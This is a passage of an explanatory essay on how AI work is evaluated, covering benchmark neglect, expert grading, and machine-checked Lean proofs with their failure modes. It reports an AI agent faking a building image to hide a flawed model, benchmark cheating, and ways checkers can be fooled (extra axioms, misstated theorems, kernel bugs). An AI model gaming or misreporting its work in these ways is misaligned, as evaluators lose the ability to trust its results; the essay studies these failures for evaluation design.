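where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair does, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 100 tools bring 5,050. An evaluator who can afford five checks per tool covers 91 percent of the dimensions in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

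This depends on α staying the same as tools are added. Wang and Huang defend the assumption by saying that tools would be no use together if none of them interacted. But each tool might interact with only four others, however many there are. Then 10 tools bring 30 dimensions and 100 tools bring 300, so five checks per tool are more than enough. One check can also cover many interactions. A test of whether an agent booked the right flight will catch a mistake in any step that led to the wrong booking. The number of unchecked dimensions also matters less than their importance. Giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities its score ignores, as Wang and Huang suggest, would be a good way to settle the question.

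Their theorem describes neglect, not the outright cheating that BenchJack found, because agents in the model can raise the score only by improving a scored quality. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that sufficiently capable agents would put effort into making their work harder to evaluate. They accept that their argument doesn't apply where evaluation covers everything that matters, which they think is possible in formal verification, where a computer checks a proof.

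### Grading by experts

An expert who judges a whole piece of work can consider qualities that nobody wrote a test for. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave models some of its regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent.

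Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

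Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmark scores and real work can diverge. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. The 17-point gap doesn't show which of these reasons applied, or that anyone gamed the index. With only 11 tasks, the gap may also be partly due to chance. If the difference between two models typically varied by 30 points from one task to the next, a 17-point gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

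The Remote Labor Index, a larger test, gives more support to ordinary benchmarks. Its developers gave agents 240 freelance jobs, such as designing a logo or drawing a floor plan, which had taken people 29 hours on average. Human graders decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* reports that, as of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3 percent of the jobs to that standard, compared with 2.5 percent for the best model a year earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came next, at 21.3 and 20.8 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9 and Gemini 4 Argon at 17.1. Epoch's benchmark index, a cheaper measure, had put those four models in the same order in October, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at the top and Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied just below them.

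Expert grading is slow and expensive because graders have to open each file in the right professional software and inspect it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture job in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed the flaws.

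The index's developers tested whether AI judges could replace the human graders. The judges ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. Evaluators could use such judges to find out which model is better, but to measure how much work a model can do, they would still need people to grade a sample of each model's work, because the size of the error differs between models.

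Experts also miss whatever the tasks leave out. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the jobs in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score wouldn't mean an agent could replace a freelancer, who also has to find out what the client wants and handle changes of plan.

Experts cannot grade everything a model does in training. If a developer ran a million attempts and each took an hour to grade, 500 people would need a year to grade them all. Training therefore has to rely mostly on automatic scores, with experts checking a small sample to see whether those scores still reflect good work.

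## Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an automatic score can be very hard to fake. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a language so precise that a program can check every step. One such language is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

Human referees used to do all the checking of proofs, and they couldn't always fully verify long ones. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes one example, Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees still couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

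### How a checker works

An even number is twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum, 2m + 2n, equals 2(m + n) by the distributive law, so it is also even. Every step in this proof applies a definition or rule that the proof checker already has. The checker rejects any proof with a step that doesn't, however convincing the argument looks.

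In Lean, a statement describes what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object that has to fit that description. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks whether the proof fits the statement. According to ammkrn's *What is the kernel?*, the kernel's main jobs are to work out what kind of object an expression is, to simplify expressions, and to decide whether two of them are equal by definition.

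Lean users have to trust only the kernel, not the tools that find proofs. They seldom write out every step of a proof. Instead, they call programs known as tactics, which search for the steps and produce a complete proof for the kernel to check. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the same division of labour in Coq, another proof assistant. If a badly written tactic or an AI's guess produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

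### Why finding is harder than checking

In 1769, Leonhard Euler guessed that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. He was wrong:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224, which anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute. Finding the example is much harder, because there are about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, and someone searching wouldn't know in advance to aim for 144. Two mathematicians found it with a computer in 1966.

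Most proofs consist of many steps rather than one calculation, but the same difference applies. Finding a proof means choosing each step from a huge number of possibilities, while checking it only means following the steps already chosen.

Machine checking comes close to making genuine proof the cheapest way to score high. A candidate without a valid proof can get one accepted only by exploiting a flaw in the statement, the assumptions or the checker. If such a flaw costs $100,000 to find, honest work is the cheapest route to a theorem that takes $300 of computing to prove, but not to one that takes $1 million. If the statement is false, honest work can't prove it at any price. Cheating is therefore most likely to be the cheaper route on the hardest problems, which also bring the most fame.

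### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement says what people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum somewhere on it. It gives three Lean versions:

- One says that, if the set isn't empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point. This is the real theorem.
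- Another omits the condition that the set isn't empty. It is false, because an empty set contains no such point.
- A third says that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The third is the most dangerous for an evaluator, because a candidate can prove it in one line and appear to have proved the theorem.

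Something similar happened in November 2025 with problem 124 on a website that collects the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a proof and wrote it in Lean within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Nobody cheated, but Aristotle had solved an easier problem than Erdős intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's Boris Alexeev, who believed the Lean version was faithful to the website. He may well have been right, since the mistake was already in the English version.

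The main safeguard is for people who know the subject to read the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, does some of this in advance by working out the most sensible version of a problem when Erdős's wording is ambiguous, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof, but experts can still disagree about whether the statement is the right one. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*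 objects that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the solver also establishes further properties. Running the checker again can't settle this dispute, because the disagreement is about what the theorem amounts to.

A paper can also differ from its accompanying Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample to a well-known conjecture, while the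 papers also claim that infinitely many exist. The Lean proof settles the conjecture, but it doesn't check everything else in the papers.

### How often translation goes wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems in English and Lean. The English and Lean versions did not match for more than half of the problems. Some Lean statements were much easier than the originals, and 16 were impossible to prove.

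They also tested AI systems that translate English into Lean. An automated judge translated each result back into English and asked a language model whether this matched the original English. People who knew Lean then checked the same translations. The table gives the share judged correct on the test problems, with up to 128 attempts per problem.

| Translator and version of the problems | Automated judge | Human experts |
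|---|---|---|
| Herald, original set | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina, original set | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Kimina, exact competition wording | 98.4% | 75.4% |

The judge gave the two translators almost the same score on the original set, where the experts found a 28-point gap. Its scores also didn't reflect how much worse Kimina did on the exact competition wording.

Such mistakes inflate the scores of proof-writing systems. Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina with the best prover they tested, and the combination solved 77.5 percent of the original test problems when every accepted proof counted. The figure fell to 49.2 percent when they excluded proofs of badly oversimplified problems. With the same exclusion, it was 69.7 percent on a corrected set of problems.

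Even a small share of bad translations can greatly inflate a prover's score, because easy statements are more likely to get a proof. Suppose 90 of 100 translations are faithful and ten are too easy, and a prover solves 30 percent of the faithful ones and 90 percent of the easy ones. It will produce 27 proofs of the right theorems and nine of the wrong ones, so a quarter of its apparent successes will come from the ten bad translations.

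These translators date from 2025, and newer ones may well be better. But a better model might not by itself solve a problem that appeared in an October 2026 experiment. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was least reliable on the steps where students most needed the check. A common reason for the mistranslations was that the student had made a small slip Lean can't express, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The system had instructions to keep the student's meaning, but it corrected the slip to get a statement that Lean would accept.

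### Extra assumptions and faulty checkers

A Lean user can also add an assumption, or axiom, without proving it. If someone adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unfinished parts of a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including any that "sorry" introduces. An honest and complete proof normally needs only three standard axioms. Someone still has to read the definitions, because a misleading one can change what a theorem means without adding an axiom.

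The manual recommends stricter checks for proofs that may have been written to trick the system, and it includes unreviewed AI proofs among them. The evaluator first writes the statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the candidate's proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and runs it through the kernel or an independent checker, or both. The most secure agent benchmarks separate the candidate from the scoring software in the same way.

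The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because a bug left part of an unusual kind of definition unchecked. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug made it possible to prove any theorem, even with comparator.

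*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian, adds that a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of receiving the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Using two checkers still helps, since a cheat has to find a flaw in each, but only if both are up to date and were written separately.

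### Proofs that nobody could read

A proof checker applies the same rules to a school exercise and to a proof that no human could have found, so it doesn't need to match the candidate's ability. A longer proof only takes more computing. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that one independent checker verifies all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 37 minutes.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude translated the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, writing about 13 million lines in 11 days. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that comparator confirmed the statement matched the one in Mathlib. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to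 check new results* puts this proof at roughly 17 million lines, which would take 590 days to read at a line a second for eight hours a day. The organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement, and News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* adds that independent checkers also accepted it.

Machine checking also makes it safe to try many problems at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Suppose 3,000 attempts fail and each produces a plausible but wrong proof. If referees miss one wrong proof in a hundred, they will accept 30, while a sound checker will accept none. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

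The release included a formally checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is NP-hard.

The next month, OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked how many edges you need to travel along to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. He proposed that you never need more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. A counterexample in 2010 exceeded his limit by 5 percent, so researchers turned to a weaker version, in which the limit could be any polynomial in the two numbers. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that they disagreed about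 whether it was true. An evaluator using expert opinion would have had no consensus to rely on. The disproof takes 57 pages and comes with a Lean check, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

Evaluators don't need to know the answer in advance, so they can use unsolved problems as a test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and allowed each AI $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent), which leaves plenty of room to measure stronger systems.

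### Work that has no such checker

A proof checker needs an exactly stated claim and rules that determine whether each step of the proof is valid. Some software meets these conditions, and programmers can use Lean to prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. But someone has to write the specification, and it is hard to specify that a program should be pleasant to use or easy to maintain.

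A proof checker can't establish claims about the physical world, because a valid derivation can start from a wrong theory. In UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Matt Pines, who runs an AI physics company, says such results need to be confirmed by experiment. There are no agreed rules for checking each step of an essay, medical advice, a design, a government policy or a forecast of sea levels in 2060. Even in mathematics, no program can certify that a problem was worth solving or that an explanation makes sense to a student.

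### Is a correct proof the goal?

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, and called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They explained that the solution of a famous problem used to be a clear sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then studied and simplified together (Romanian text in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*). Solving problems was a good proxy for understanding as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it. An AI that produces millions of lines of valid code can solve a problem without anyone understanding the solution, even if it doesn't game the checker.

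The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but not that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians, including himself, mostly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to do so. His failed attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, when he was about 11, is a good example of what a finished proof can't replace. While trying, he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him understand polynomials years later.

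In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that true results are worth having whether or not we understand them. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that for decades universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers.

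Nguyen is right that a correct answer can be useful by itself. UA.News describes a proof, found with Claude, of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped formulate. Aaronson says he doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct, and researchers can now stop pursuing an approach it rules out. The medallists' complaint is about what the check covers, so a more accurate checker wouldn't resolve it. A university that wants its students to understand mathematics will have to score their explanations as well as their proofs, and it still needs people to score the explanations.
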